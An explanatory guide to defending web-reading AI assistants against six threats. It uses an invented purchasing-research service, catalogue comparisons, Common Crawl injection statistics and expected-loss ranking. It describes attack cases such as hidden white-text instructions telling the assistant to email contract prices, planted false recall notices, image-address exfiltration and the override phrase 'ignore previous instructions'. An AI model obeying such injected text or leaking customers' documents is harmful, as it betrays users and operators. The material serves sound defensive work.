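# Defending AI services that read the web against injection, poisoning, extraction and related attacks

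## The web-reading AI service and the six threats to it

A web-reading AI service uses a language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next, to process pages it fetches from the public web while serving users. Examples include search engines that write out answers, research assistants and agents that operate a browser. Strangers write both the pages the service reads and the questions it receives, and many operators also store what the service has read or train further models on it. The service therefore faces six threats: prompt injection, data poisoning, inversion, membership inference, extraction and denial of service.

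The damage any of these threats can do depends on the system around the model. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) points out that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that is allowed to write to a database.

### An example service

The company in this example is invented, as are its service and numbers. It sells a purchasing-research assistant to purchasing departments that want to know who makes a part, at what price and how reliably. The assistant reads one million web pages a month and indexes them beside documents that customers upload in confidence, such as contracts, price lists and draft tenders. It can also send email, for instance to ask suppliers for quotations. The company sells access through an API, an interface through which other firms' programs send the assistant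 questions and collect the answers. It also runs a second, small model for help requests, which it has fine-tuned (trained further on a narrow set of examples) on customers' past support tickets.

### One request, from the web page to the answer

Suppose a customer asks which hydraulic pump makers can deliver within six weeks, and whether any of them charges less than the price in the current contract. Much of the work needed to answer happened before the customer asked.

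The service first uses a crawler to download pages from manufacturers, dealers, trade magazines and forums. Anyone who owns one of these sites or can post a review on it can add text to what the crawler downloads. Fetching also sends a little information out, because a site's owner sees every address the crawler requests. If an address included a customer's price, the request would reveal that price to the owner.

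Next, software extracts the page's text, stripping out layout and code. White letters on a white background, which no human visitor would notice, come out as ordinary text unless the software checks for them.

The service then splits the text into passages and computes an embedding for each one, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The service stores the passages and their embeddings in the retrieval index, which it later searches for material to give the model. It processes customers' confidential documents the same way and stores them in the same index.

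When the question arrives, the service computes an embedding for that too and looks for the closest passages. Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025) formalize this process in *RAG Security and Privacy*. The index holds documents *D* = {*d*₁, …, *d*ₙ}. A retriever *R* takes the query *q* and returns the *k* documents most similar to it, *D*_q = *R*(*q*, *D*), and the language model *G* produces the answer *y* = *G*(*q*, *D*_q). A stranger who can add one document to *D* and word it to rank among the top *k* for a likely question can write part of the model's input without altering the model. The paper places the risk to integrity at the step where documents enter the index, and a risk to privacy at the last step, where the answer may repeat retrieved passages word for word.

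The model now receives one long text containing the company's hidden instructions (the system prompt), the customer's question, the retrieved passages and any notes from earlier sessions. Data and instructions share a single channel. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), attributes many of the weaknesses of these applications to this design.

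Instead of an answer, the model may produce a request to use a tool, such as one that runs another search, opens a page or sends an email. The software around the model carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the cycle repeats. A page that the model reads in one round can therefore influence which pages it opens in the next. Of these tools, email poses the greatest risk to confidentiality because it can send text directly to a stranger.

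The assistant may save some of what it processes to memory, the notes it keeps for later sessions, such as "prefers suppliers with local stock". If it saves a sentence from a stranger's web page, that sentence stays in memory even after the stranger takes the page down.

Finally, the service sends the answer to the customer or to an API client's program, which may insert it into a web page or build a command from it without a person checking it. If the customer complains to the help desk, the complaint becomes a support ticket, which the company may use to train the small model.

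### The six threats

Prompt injection is text that makes a model depart from its developer's instructions. It is direct when the user types it and indirect when it arrives in content that the model reads. On the example service, a pump maker's product page might contain an instruction, in white letters, to email the customer's current contract price to a certain address. Natanzi and Tang distinguish injection from jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break its safety rules. An attacker may use injection to jailbreak a model, but may equally want data or the use of a tool.

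Data poisoning means planting content in a training set, a retrieval index or a stored memory so that later answers change. A rival manufacturer could publish a dozen pages about a product recall that never happened and wait for the assistant to retrieve them. According to *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), an attacker who poisons training data can target the model's responses to particular inputs, reduce its accuracy in general, or plant a backdoor, which is a trigger that makes an otherwise normal model behave badly.

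An inversion attack reconstructs private inputs or training data from a model's outputs, or a text from its embedding. In the older form, the attacker repeatedly adjusts an input to maximize a classifier's confidence in one class, which produces a typical member of that class. The example service is more directly exposed because its embeddings represent confidential documents. Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, describe an eavesdropper who intercepts the embeddings in vector searches and reconstructs personal data from them. The same eavesdropper could recover the substance of a customer's question about a draft tender.

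Membership inference means working out whether a given record was in the training set or is in the retrieval index. A pump maker that has obtained a competitor's confidential quotation could ask questions built around its wording and judge from the answers whether the assistant has that quotation on file, and so whether the competitor is bidding. Arzanipour and colleagues define the index version as a game. A referee flips a coin to decide whether a document *d*\* comes from inside or outside the index. The attacker submits a query, receives the answer along with *d*\*, and guesses how the coin fell. The service protects membership if every efficient attacker's chance of guessing right is within a negligible amount of one half. The attacker is given the document, so the game tests only whether its presence in the index stays secret.

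Extraction covers two attacks with different victims. In model extraction, an attacker copies a model's parameters or behaviour through queries. For example, an API client sends the assistant a very large number of purchasing questions and trains a cheaper competitor on the answers. In data extraction, an attacker gets the service to output stored text, such as another customer's price list.

Denial of service here is mostly resource exhaustion, in which easily sent requests or planted content trigger heavy computation. A user of the example service might ask for a comparison of every pump on the market, with sources, in fifty languages. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems, distinguishes floods of simple queries from small numbers of very demanding ones, and notes that the latter may be harder to detect and block. The operator can lose money even without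 an outage, because if it pays for computation by use, its bill grows as extra capacity switches on automatically.

### What an attacker can extract

The word "extraction" causes confusion because it covers two attacks, copying a model and recovering stored text, that differ in what the attacker gains and who is harmed. It also appears in "text extraction", the harmless step after fetching.

Model extraction harms the company that paid for the training. Kiribuchi and colleagues list what researchers have recovered by querying various kinds of models: the architecture, training settings, the weights, the boundaries at which a classifier's output changes, or a working imitation of the model. Training a copy on another model's answers is called distillation, and developers routinely do it to make smaller versions of their own models. Kiribuchi and colleagues use the word only for authorised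 training, so they distinguish distillation from theft by whether there is permission. Many providers' terms of service forbid training copies on their models' answers.

Data extraction mostly hurts the people the text is about, and it can target training data, indexed documents or hidden instructions. A model can output training data it has memorised. In one attack that Kiribuchi and colleagues recount, the attacker supplies an opening that could plausibly precede private text, generates many continuations, and uses membership inference to pick out those that appeared in the training data. In the example service, the support tickets used to train the small model are vulnerable to this attack. Indexed documents can leak even if the model has not memorised them, because retrieval gives it their exact words with each question. Hidden instructions sit in the system prompt, which Natanzi and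 Tang advise developers to treat as configuration that somebody will eventually recover, and so not to use for storing passwords.

Protecting one of these stores does little to protect the others. Training methods that reduce memorisation do not protect the index if the retriever lets a customer search someone else's documents. Strict access rules on the index do not protect a secret that a developer has written into the system prompt.

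### Three ways in

Strangers can reach the service through incoming content, questions and answers at the interface, and data entering training. In their taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues call the corresponding attacker capabilities resource control, query access and training data control. They add a fourth, model control, for attackers who can change a model's parameters, for example through a public fine-tuning interface. The example company offers no such interface, but it could still inherit a backdoor if it built its small model on a downloaded one, since researchers have found backdoors that survive later fine-tuning.

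The table sets the threats against the three entry points, with extraction split in two. All the cases are invented.

| Threat | Content coming in | Questions and answers | Data entering training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | An order in white letters on a supplier's page | An order that a user types | A planted trigger phrase that later unlocks forbidden behaviour |
| Data poisoning | A false recall notice in the index | A false "fact" that a user gets into shared memory | Support tickets that teach a wrong answer |
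| Inversion | – | Private text rebuilt from outputs or embeddings | – |
| Membership inference | – | Questions that test for one document or ticket | – |
| Data extraction | A hidden order to email a stored contract | A request to recite a price list | – |
| Model extraction | – | Mass questions through the API | – |
| Resource exhaustion | A page that sets off hundreds of searches | Floods of questions, or a few very heavy ones | – |

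A dash means that an attack does not usually start at that point, but an attacker can combine entry points. For example, Kiribuchi and colleagues list training-data leakage as an effect of poisoning when the attacker can both plant examples and send many queries.

The first column needs the most attention because a single web page can carry three different kinds of attack. A pump maker's page might contain an instruction ("forward this comparison to the address below"), a falsehood (a delivery time of two weeks when the truth is ten) or a task that wastes resources ("confirm current stock with each of these 400 dealers"). MITRE lists the last of these as agentic resource consumption, in which injected text causes an agent to make needless tool calls or hand tasks to itself in a loop. This attack exhausts the service's resources through prompt injection, and a limit on how many questions each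 user may ask would not catch it, since the user asked only one.

The falsehood is a different kind of threat. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, studied language models that grade other models' answers. Maloyan divided attacks on these models into instructive attacks, which inject a direct command, and content attacks, which shift the verdict through the material being judged. The same division applies to web pages. A filter that searches for commands will miss a wrong delivery time, because it contains no command and looks exactly like a right one.

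Attackers can also chain the threats. In an example from Natanzi and Tang, an injection arrives in a poisoned document, uses odd Unicode characters to avoid detection, makes the model reveal its hidden instructions and then calls a tool that has more privileges than it needs. Four labels apply to that attack, and an operator who assigned each label to a separate team could easily leave no team responsible for the whole attack.

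### How the main catalogues divide the ground

Four public catalogues cover most of this territory. They disagree less about the attacks than about how to sort them.

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues sorts attacks by what the attacker wants to damage (availability, integrity or privacy), with further headings for misuse and the supply chain. Because one technique can serve several aims, some attacks are listed more than once, and prompt injection appears under four of the five headings. Kiribuchi and colleagues object that this makes the taxonomy hard to use. Model poisoning has three identifiers, and they consider "indirect prompt injection" and "misaligned outputs" to be the same attack described from two perspectives. Since June 2025, the taxonomy's publication page has also carried a notice of an error on the page where the index of attack identifiers begins.

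The Japanese guide sorts by technical method instead. It lists eleven types of attack and, separately, eleven effects, with links between the two. This removes most of the duplicates but makes some categories very broad. Six of NIST's entries fall under prompt injection, and the guide's comparison with ATLAS also puts the poisoning of a retrieval index there, because the guide's "data poisoning" category covers only training data. A false recall notice that contains no command fits neither category well.

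MITRE's ATLAS groups techniques under sixteen tactics, which are the attacker's goals at different stages of an attack, from reconnaissance through initial access and persistence to exfiltration and impact. This suits a team that has to reconstruct an incident. Some techniques overlap. For example, "denial of AI service" and "cost harvesting" both include inputs that demand heavy computation, and differ mainly in whether the attacker wants to cause an outage or a large bill. The catalogue also changes quickly. MITRE (2026) credits a single project with helping to update it and expand it by more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, so the gaps that Kiribuchi and colleagues found in an earlier version may since have closed.

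OWASP, best known for its list of the ten most critical web-application risks, maintains two relevant documents. The August 2025 edition of its AI Exchange groups attacks by when and where they happen, whether during development, through ordinary use of the model, or against the running system. A web-reading service blurs the first two categories, because its index takes in new material every day while customers are using it. Singh and colleagues summarise the 2025 edition of the other document, OWASP's ranked Top 10 for language-model applications, which mixes attacks (prompt injection) with design faults (excessive agency, meaning too much freedom to act) and outcomes (misinformation). It has no separate entry for model extraction or membership inference.

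| Threat | Vassilev and colleagues: attacker's goal | Kiribuchi and colleagues: method | OWASP AI Exchange: time and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Availability, integrity, privacy, misuse | Prompt injection | Through use |
| Data poisoning | Availability, integrity; backdoors also under privacy | Data poisoning (training data only) | Development |
| Inversion | Privacy, as "reconstruction" | Model inversion; data reconstruction | Through use, in one entry with membership inference |
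| Membership inference | Privacy | Membership inference | Through use, in one entry with inversion |
| Data extraction | Privacy | Data extraction for training data; prompt injection for indexed documents | Through use, as sensitive output |
| Model extraction | Privacy | Model extraction | Through use, as model theft |
| Resource exhaustion | Availability | Energy-latency attack | Through use, as failure or malfunction |

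The supplier's page that instructs the assistant to email a customer's price list would fall under privacy in NIST's taxonomy, under prompt injection in the Japanese guide, with leakage of internal data as the effect, and under threats through use in the AI Exchange. In OWASP's Top 10, it involves prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. Anyone who adds up incidents or test results across these catalogues first has to check that no event is counted more than once.

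## Ranking the threats for a particular service

An operator's priorities depend on what its service stores, what the service can do and who would gain from attacking it, so the operator cannot take them from any of these catalogues. It can rank the threats in three steps. First it removes those that the service's design rules out. Then it estimates how many times a year each remaining threat will succeed, and finally it multiplies that number by the damage one success would cause. The last two steps involve guesses, and much of the work is finding out which guesses change the ranking.

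### Striking out threats by design

Five questions about the design settle most of the first step.

| Question | What drops out if the answer is no | What stays even so |
|---|---|---|
| Does the organisation train or fine-tune a model? | Poisoning of its own training data; membership inference and extraction aimed at that data | A backdoor or bias inherited from the supplier's model |
| Does it hold private documents? | Inversion of private embeddings; membership tests and extraction aimed at the index | Leaks of the system prompt or of users' own questions |
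| Does it offer an API? | The easiest route to model extraction | Slower copying through the ordinary user interface |
| Can the model act, for instance by sending email? | Injections that send, buy or delete something | Injections that distort the answer |
| Does it keep an index or a memory? | Poisoning that lasts from one session to the next | False statements on a page the model is reading now |

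The answer to all five questions is yes for the example service, so the company cannot rule out any of the threats. The questions still narrow the work, because the answers differ between parts of the service. The company bought its main model and fine-tunes only the small one, so the support tickets are its only training data at risk.

A "no" often shifts responsibility for a threat to another firm without removing its effects. OWASP noted in the 2024 version of its AI Exchange that the maker of a bought model may take the blame if training data leaks, but the firm using the model still suffers if someone has manipulated the model's behaviour. OWASP therefore advised operators to settle who is responsible for each remaining threat, and to get assurance that suppliers and hosting providers are dealing with their share.

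In the same version, OWASP told operators of generative models to ignore model inversion and rated both inversion and membership inference as "low to zero" risks for such models. That is defensible for the older attacks OWASP had in mind, because they rely on the model's confidence scores and users of a chat service generally see only text.

The shortcut fails for the example service. Without any confidence scores, an eavesdropper can rebuild a draft tender from its embedding, and a pump maker can ask questions built around a competitor's quotation. OWASP's guidance elsewhere in the document conflicted with the shortcut. It told operators to treat a retrieval store, including its embeddings, like training data, and warned that a service would probably not respect the original access rights to retrieved documents. An operator who applied the shortcut and overlooked that advice would dismiss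 two threats to the documents its customers most want to protect.

OWASP has since moved the Exchange to a new site, and the August 2025 edition still lists inversion and membership inference among its threats through use. It is safer to remove these two from the list only if the service holds neither private documents nor private training data. How well the attacks work is a separate matter that affects their likelihood.

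### Likelihood from recorded incidents

Records of past incidents are the obvious source for estimating how likely each threat is. OWASP used such a record for the first time in the August 2026 edition of its Top 10 for language-model applications. Steve Wilson, the project's founder, described the method to ReversingLabs, a software-security company. The project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, then built classifiers to read them. Of those incidents, 6,639 (86%) had enough detail to sort.

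Incident data makes up a quarter of the final ranking, and a vote among practitioners makes up the rest. The project leaders did not want one noisy year of data to override the judgement of hundreds of people. They think a quarter is enough to move an entry by a tier when the vote and the incident data differ widely.

The table below follows the order given in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an account of the new edition by the web-security company Invicti. The last column relates each entry to the threats a web-reading service faces.

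| 2026 | 2025 | Entry | Bearing on a web-reading service's threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | Prompt injection |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Data extraction |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | Raises the loss from an injection |
| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | Poisoning inherited from a supplier |
| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | Data poisoning |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | Resource exhaustion, model extraction |
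| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | Same harm as poisoning, with or without an attacker |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure | Data extraction, especially of the system prompt |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Inversion, poisoning of the index |
| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | Carries an attack on into other software |

Prompt injection ranked first in OWASP's top ten because of the vote. On incidents alone, it would have dropped off the list. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP as explaining that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database".

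The record probably undercounts injection. Vulnerability databases mainly collect flaws in products that many firms use, and a company whose custom assistant has emailed out a price list has little reason to publish the incident. If it does, a classifier may well file the case under information disclosure, since the leak is what people noticed.

But OWASP's explanation would fit almost any number, since it takes a low count as proof of effort and readers would have taken a high one as proof of danger. The count would also be low if practitioners overrated the risk, perhaps because injection makes a vivid conference demonstration. Wilson's other remarks are also hard to reconcile with the explanation. He told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are learning to detect them. If so, the models' own resistance is unlikely to be keeping the count down,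 though limits on what a fooled model can do might be.

The weighting is also hard to reconcile with the final order. Invicti reports that the vote and the record fully agreed only on sensitive information disclosure. If disclosure came second in both, a weighted average of places would give it a score of 2. Prompt injection, first in the vote and eleventh at best in the record, would score at least ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 11 = 3.5, so disclosure would lead the list. The project must therefore have averaged something other than places, such as vote totals, or also counted the editors' reading of the evidence.

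Two other movements are more informative for a web-reading service. Excessive agency rose from sixth to third, and OWASP's announcement (2026) quotes Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity calling it the risk on which expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly. Invicti says this of two different entries, so the claim needs some caution. Misinformation shows the opposite pattern to injection: practitioners rank it near the bottom, but it ranks near the top in the incident record. A purchasing department that orders from the wrong supplier loses the same money whether a rival planted the false delivery time or the model hallucinated it. The company should therefore not treat every wrong answer in its complaint log as evidence of poisoning.

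The example company can't calculate an incident rate from any of this, because nobody counted the services that ran all year without trouble or the attacks that failed. Counting attempts as well as successes helps to decide between OWASP's explanation and the sceptical one, and the public web is one place where researchers can count both.

### Injections already on the web

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari and Acharya (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". The search covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). Tutorials and news articles about injection contain the same phrases, so the researchers validated the 27,860 matches, partly in groups of near-identical cases. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676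 pages and 285 hosts.

The sites' own operators planted 80.6% of these injections, contributors such as people posting job advertisements planted 17.6%, and commenters planted 1.8%. So if a pump maker's page contains an injected instruction, the pump maker most likely put it there.

Few of them wanted to steal anything. The researchers added cases from two search engines for internet-connected machines, Censys and Shodan, which brought the total to 15,387, and sorted them by purpose, with some cases falling under more than one:

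- 8,469 told the model to produce rubbish, such as hundreds of random numbers.
- 4,093 tried to protect personal or copyrighted material from reuse.
- 3,096 tried to expose automated visitors, for instance by asking any AI to include a certain word in its reply.
- 1,521 promoted a product, source or person.
- 13 tried to obtain hidden instructions or secrets.

The wording was repetitive, with 54 templates producing 95% of the cases, and 87% of the injections were invisible to human visitors. Injections also often persist, and 66% of the affected Common Crawl pages with an archived copy from a year earlier already contained one then.

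To see whether models obey such text, Khodayari and Acharya drew 100 different injections from the collection and gave each affected page to 13 models in four forms, for a total of 5,200 trials. The task was always to summarise the page. The four forms were plain text; a snapshot, which describes the page as a browser displays it; HTML, which keeps the markup; and the raw response, which adds the technical headers the server sends with the page. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

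| Form of the page | Injection obeyed | Model failed to answer | Obeyed, leaving out failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% | 1.4% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% | 0.3% |

On plain text, small models obeyed 8.0% of the time, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups. The researchers think markup helps because it shows the model that the text was hidden. They also warn that the rates for HTML and raw responses are low partly because some pages were too long for some models to process. Excluding those failures does not close the gap with plain text, but the correction is imperfect because the small models failed most often and were also the easiest to fool.

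The plain-text figure may be too low for a different reason. Stripping a page to its text removes headers and comments, which contain many of the injections, so in some of those trials the injection may never have reached the model. If so, the success rate among injections that did reach it would be higher.

Google scanned several editions of the same archive. It searched for known phrases, used its Gemini model to judge whether the text fitted the page around it, and had people review the results. It found pranks, advertising, attempts to turn AI visitors away, a few attempts at data theft and some commands to delete the user's files. One page used an injection to lure AI readers to a second page that streamed text endlessly to exhaust their resources. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google judged the attacks unsophisticated and saw little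 use of the stronger methods researchers had already published.

If the number kept rising by 32% every three months, it would triple in a year. But Google published no counts, and an increase from 25 cases to 33 would also be a 32% rise. The finding is a good reason to repeat the estimate regularly, but it is too weak to support a forecast.

Both scans make it less likely that defences alone explain the missing incidents. They found attempts, but most came from people annoyed by scrapers, and theft was rare. At least in late 2025, there were few serious attacks on the open web for defences to stop.

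### From pages read to orders obeyed

These figures allow a rough estimate of the background risk. If a service reads *N* pages, of which a share *r* contain an injection, and the model obeys a share *c* of those injections, it will obey about *N* × *r* × *c* injections.

The share *r* is 9,676 divided by 1.2 billion, or about 8 pages per million. Measured values of *c* range from 0.2% to 8%, so a service should expect to obey between 0.02 and 0.6 of these injections per million pages it reads. The example service reads a million pages a month, so it should expect to obey between one every five years and one every seven weeks. If it turns pages into plain text and uses a larger model, *c* is between 2.4% and 3.4%, and it should expect to obey two or three a year.

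Most of those would produce a page of random numbers or an odd summary. Attempts to obtain data appeared on only 10 of the 11,722 affected pages across all three sources. Multiplying the rate of affected pages by that share gives one such page in 145 million. Even if the example service followed 8% of injected instructions, it would follow one that tried to obtain data only about once every 150 years.

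Khodayari and Acharya call their count a lower bound. Their keyword search finds only known wording, so it would miss injections in other languages, in images, in disguised spelling or in unlisted phrases. A site can also show an injection only to visitors that look like AI agents and give the archive's crawler a clean page. Pages behind a login are mostly absent from the archive.

Injections are also spread unevenly. One template accounted for 1,463 pages on two hosts, so including or skipping those hosts can change a crawl's count by hundreds. The rate was lower among the 10,000 most popular sites and highest between ranks 100,000 and one million, with shopping and job sites among the worse categories. An assistant that reads small dealers' catalogues will probably encounter more than 8 per million. If fifty customers' questions retrieve the same page, the model processes any injection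 on it fifty times and could obey it each time.

The calculation doesn't apply to a targeted attacker, because the eight pages per million contain generic messages aimed at any AI system that happens to read them. A pump maker who wants a rival's prices can put a malicious instruction on its own product page, knowing that the assistant will fetch that page when somebody asks about pumps, so the chance of exposure is close to one. The attacker can also open an account, test wordings on the assistant and publish the one that works. Even a wording that succeeds only 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 independent readings, since 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63.

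No public source gives the number of such attackers for a given service, so the operator has to estimate it from motive. Suppose 2,000 suppliers appear in the example service's answers, one in a thousand tries an attack in a given year, and 15% of the attempts leak a document. That gives 2,000 × 0.001 × 0.15 = 0.3 leaks a year. All three numbers are invented, but a colleague can dispute each one separately, whereas a single label such as "high" is harder to dispute.

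### Expected loss on the example service

In the third step, the company multiplies the number of successful attacks it expects in a year by the average loss from each. To avoid counting an event twice, it records the event under the threat that started it. For example, a leaked contract counts as prompt injection if instructions on a web page caused the service to email it out, and as data extraction if another customer got it by asking. The losses include those of customers whose documents leak, because counting only the company's own would underrate the threats that mainly hurt other people.

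All figures in this table are invented. Model extraction and data extraction have a row each, so the table ranks seven threats.

| Threat | Successes per year | Loss per success (€) | Expected loss per year (€) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 0.3 | 800,000 | 240,000 |
| Data poisoning | 4 | 30,000 | 120,000 |
| Data extraction | 0.1 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Resource exhaustion | 6 | 10,000 | 60,000 |
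| Model extraction | 0.1 | 400,000 | 40,000 |
| Membership inference | 0.05 | 200,000 | 10,000 |
| Inversion | 0.01 | 800,000 | 8,000 |

The ranking is only as reliable as the guesses behind it, so each row below changes one guess and leaves the others as they were.

| Changed assumption | New expected loss per year (€) | Change of rank |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves every new email recipient, so a successful injection costs €50,000 | Prompt injection: 15,000 | First to fifth |
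| One supplier in 10,000 attacks, instead of one in 1,000 | Prompt injection: 24,000 | First to fifth |
| Customers confirm delivery times and recalls before ordering, so a false fact costs €5,000 | Data poisoning: 20,000 | Second to fifth |
| A fault in the access rules raises leaks between customers to one every two years | Data extraction: 500,000 | Third to first |
| Inversion is ten times as frequent | Inversion: 80,000 | Seventh to fourth |

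Prompt injection ranks first only if the company expects more than 0.15 leaks a year, because at that frequency it costs the same as poisoning. The first guess was 0.3, so poisoning would rank first if that guess were more than twice the true figure, and nobody can estimate the behaviour of hostile suppliers closely enough to rule that out.

Part of the ranking holds even if the estimates are far off. Suppose each figure in the last column of the first table could be three times too high or three times too low. Data extraction could then cost as little as €33,000, while membership inference could cost at most €30,000 and inversion €24,000. The top three threats therefore stay above the bottom two, though the order within the top three is uncertain. The company can reasonably start work on all three at once. It can spend its next hour of analysis on how often targeted injection occurs and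 how sound its access rules are, because better estimates of these would change the plan.

The table also shows how much defences are worth. Requiring approval of new recipients cuts the expected loss from injection by €225,000 a year, leaving a residual risk of €15,000. The control is worth having on this ground alone if the extra work costs the company and its customers less than €225,000 a year.

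An average can hide a loss that the company would not survive. A €5 million leak once in fifty years and a €10,000 bill ten times a year both average €100,000 a year, but a small firm can pay the bills, while the leak may bankrupt it. The firm should list the worst plausible loss beside each average and give priority to any threat whose worst case exceeds what the firm could pay.

The rows also depend on each other. One mistake in the access rules would let customers read each other's files, make membership tests trivial and let an attacker steal more data through an injected instruction. Changing one assumption at a time understates the effect of such a mistake.

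### The same procedure for two other services

A read-only summariser that a user points at one public page at a time has no private documents, index, memory, API or tools, and its operator trains nothing. The first step therefore rules out poisoning, inversion and membership inference, and leaves little data to extract beyond the system prompt. Model extraction is possible only slowly, through the user interface. If the summariser also reads a million pages a month, the background estimate gives at most eight obeyed injections a year, which would cost up to €4,000 at an invented €500 per spoiled summary. Resource exhaustion, which ranked fourth for the example company, ranks first here if the company's figure of €60,000 is used.

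The operator should check that the "read-only" summariser cannot send data out. Invicti notes that the 2026 list now includes a warning about programs that automatically fetch images or other outside resources mentioned in a model's output. Even if the summariser has no tool for sending data, an injected instruction could make it write an image address containing the user's question. The user's browser would then send the question to the attacker when it loaded the image.

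Now suppose the example company starts retraining its small model every month on crawled pages. Poisoned text would then affect answers even when the service hadn't retrieved the poisoned page, and deleting that page would not undo the damage. With an invented frequency of one bad training run every two years and a loss of €600,000 each, poisoning costs an average of €300,000 a year, more than prompt injection. Membership inference also matters more, because the owner of private or copyrighted text in the crawl may want proof that the company trained on it.

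OWASP's list is the same for all three services. If the operators worked down it from the top, the summariser's operator would waste money, and the company that trains on crawled data would deal with four other threats before poisoning.

### Expected loss and ordinal scores

Many security teams score threats without estimating their frequency or financial cost. DREAD is a common scheme, named after its five criteria: damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. The team scores each threat on each criterion, then adds or averages the scores.

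In *Securing Educational LLMs*, Zahid, Sewwandi and colleagues (2025) collected fifty attacks on language models in education from a literature review and ranked them using DREAD. They rated four as critical: token smuggling (disguising forbidden words so that a filter misses them), adversarial prompts, direct injection and multi-step jailbreaks. They chose DREAD because it is quick and simple to interpret, and because they regard its criteria as independent of one another.

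That independence is doubtful. An attack that anybody can find and repeat is usually easy to exploit as well, so DREAD tends to reward ease three times and damage once. Invented marks out of ten for the example service show the effect:

| Attack | Damage | Reproducibility | Exploitability | Affected users | Discoverability | Average | Expected loss (€) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very heavy questions that run up the bill | 3 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8.0 | 60,000 |
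| A page that orders the assistant to email a contract | 9 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 5.2 | 240,000 |

The two methods rank the attacks in opposite orders. Adding marks means an attack that does little harm can rank high because it is easy, and a mark of 9 for damage does not mean three times the damage of a 3. In euros, one leaked contract costs eighty times as much as one inflated bill. An average of 5.2 also doesn't show how much the company should pay to lower it.

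The euro figures are also guesses, and they look more precise than they are. For a first sorting of fifty attacks in an afternoon, DREAD is probably the better tool. But a company that predicted six exhaustion attacks and counted forty knows by the end of the year how wrong it was, whereas nobody can find out that a score of 8.0 should have been 6.5. It is sensible to use ordinal scores to shorten a long list, and expected loss to rank the few threats that compete for the same budget.

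### Legal minimums

The law can require a defence against a threat that ranks last in the calculation. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, their protection must cover data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, and attacks on confidentiality. Prompt injection, which the article does not name, fits most naturally under inputs designed to make the model err.

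The duty depends on what the service is for. Comparing pump makers is unlikely to count as high-risk, but screening job applicants does. If the operator moved the example service from pumps to recruitment, it would come under Article 15. It would also enter a field where attacks have already begun. Khodayari and Acharya found 48 injections on 23 hosts, all intended to promote a job candidate.

The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, had entered into force and postponed most of the Act's high-risk duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety rules. Older guides give the previous start date, August 2026.

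The European standards body ETSI has published a broader baseline, EN 304 223, with thirteen principles for securing AI systems over their whole life. The standard is voluntary, though a customer can make it binding by contract. One provision calls for developers and operators to analyse the threats to their systems, and recommends that they include data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference. The example company may still rank inversion last, but to follow the baseline it has to keep inversion in the analysis and record the reason for its rank.

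## Limiting the damage from injected instructions

Prompt injection came first in the example company's ranking. The company can use cleaner text, markings, training and filters to make the assistant less likely to follow instructions on a web page. It can also restrict what the assistant can do if it does follow one. Restrictions on actions work much better against an attacker who keeps trying new wordings, but they make the service somewhat less useful.

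### Why a language model enforces no boundary

The example assistant's model receives the system prompt, the customer's question and the pump maker's page as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. Training makes the model likely to follow the system prompt and ignore orders on the page, but this is only a learned tendency, and no part of the model checks who wrote a sentence before it affects the output.

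Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an attack on databases. In SQL injection, a program pastes a visitor's text into a database command, so the visitor can type something that changes the command. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database engine never treats the text as a command. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, recalls choosing the name "prompt injection" because developers make the same mistake in both cases, joining trusted and untrusted text.

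In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025, David C argues that comparing the two attacks misleads developers about how to fix prompt injection. A database engine processes commands and data differently, so developers can enforce the separation. They have no such separation to enforce in a language model, where "there is only ever 'next token'". David C prefers to treat prompt injection as a confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a more privileged program into acting for them. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but the article calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because they can only make the trick rarer and less harmful. A system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor place to use a language model.

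Willison and David C disagree more about the name than about the problem, since Willison also knows of no reliable way to make a model obey one part of its input and not another. Their argument shows that current models can't be guaranteed to do this, but not how often they fail. A model that failed once in a billion readings would be safe enough for most purposes.

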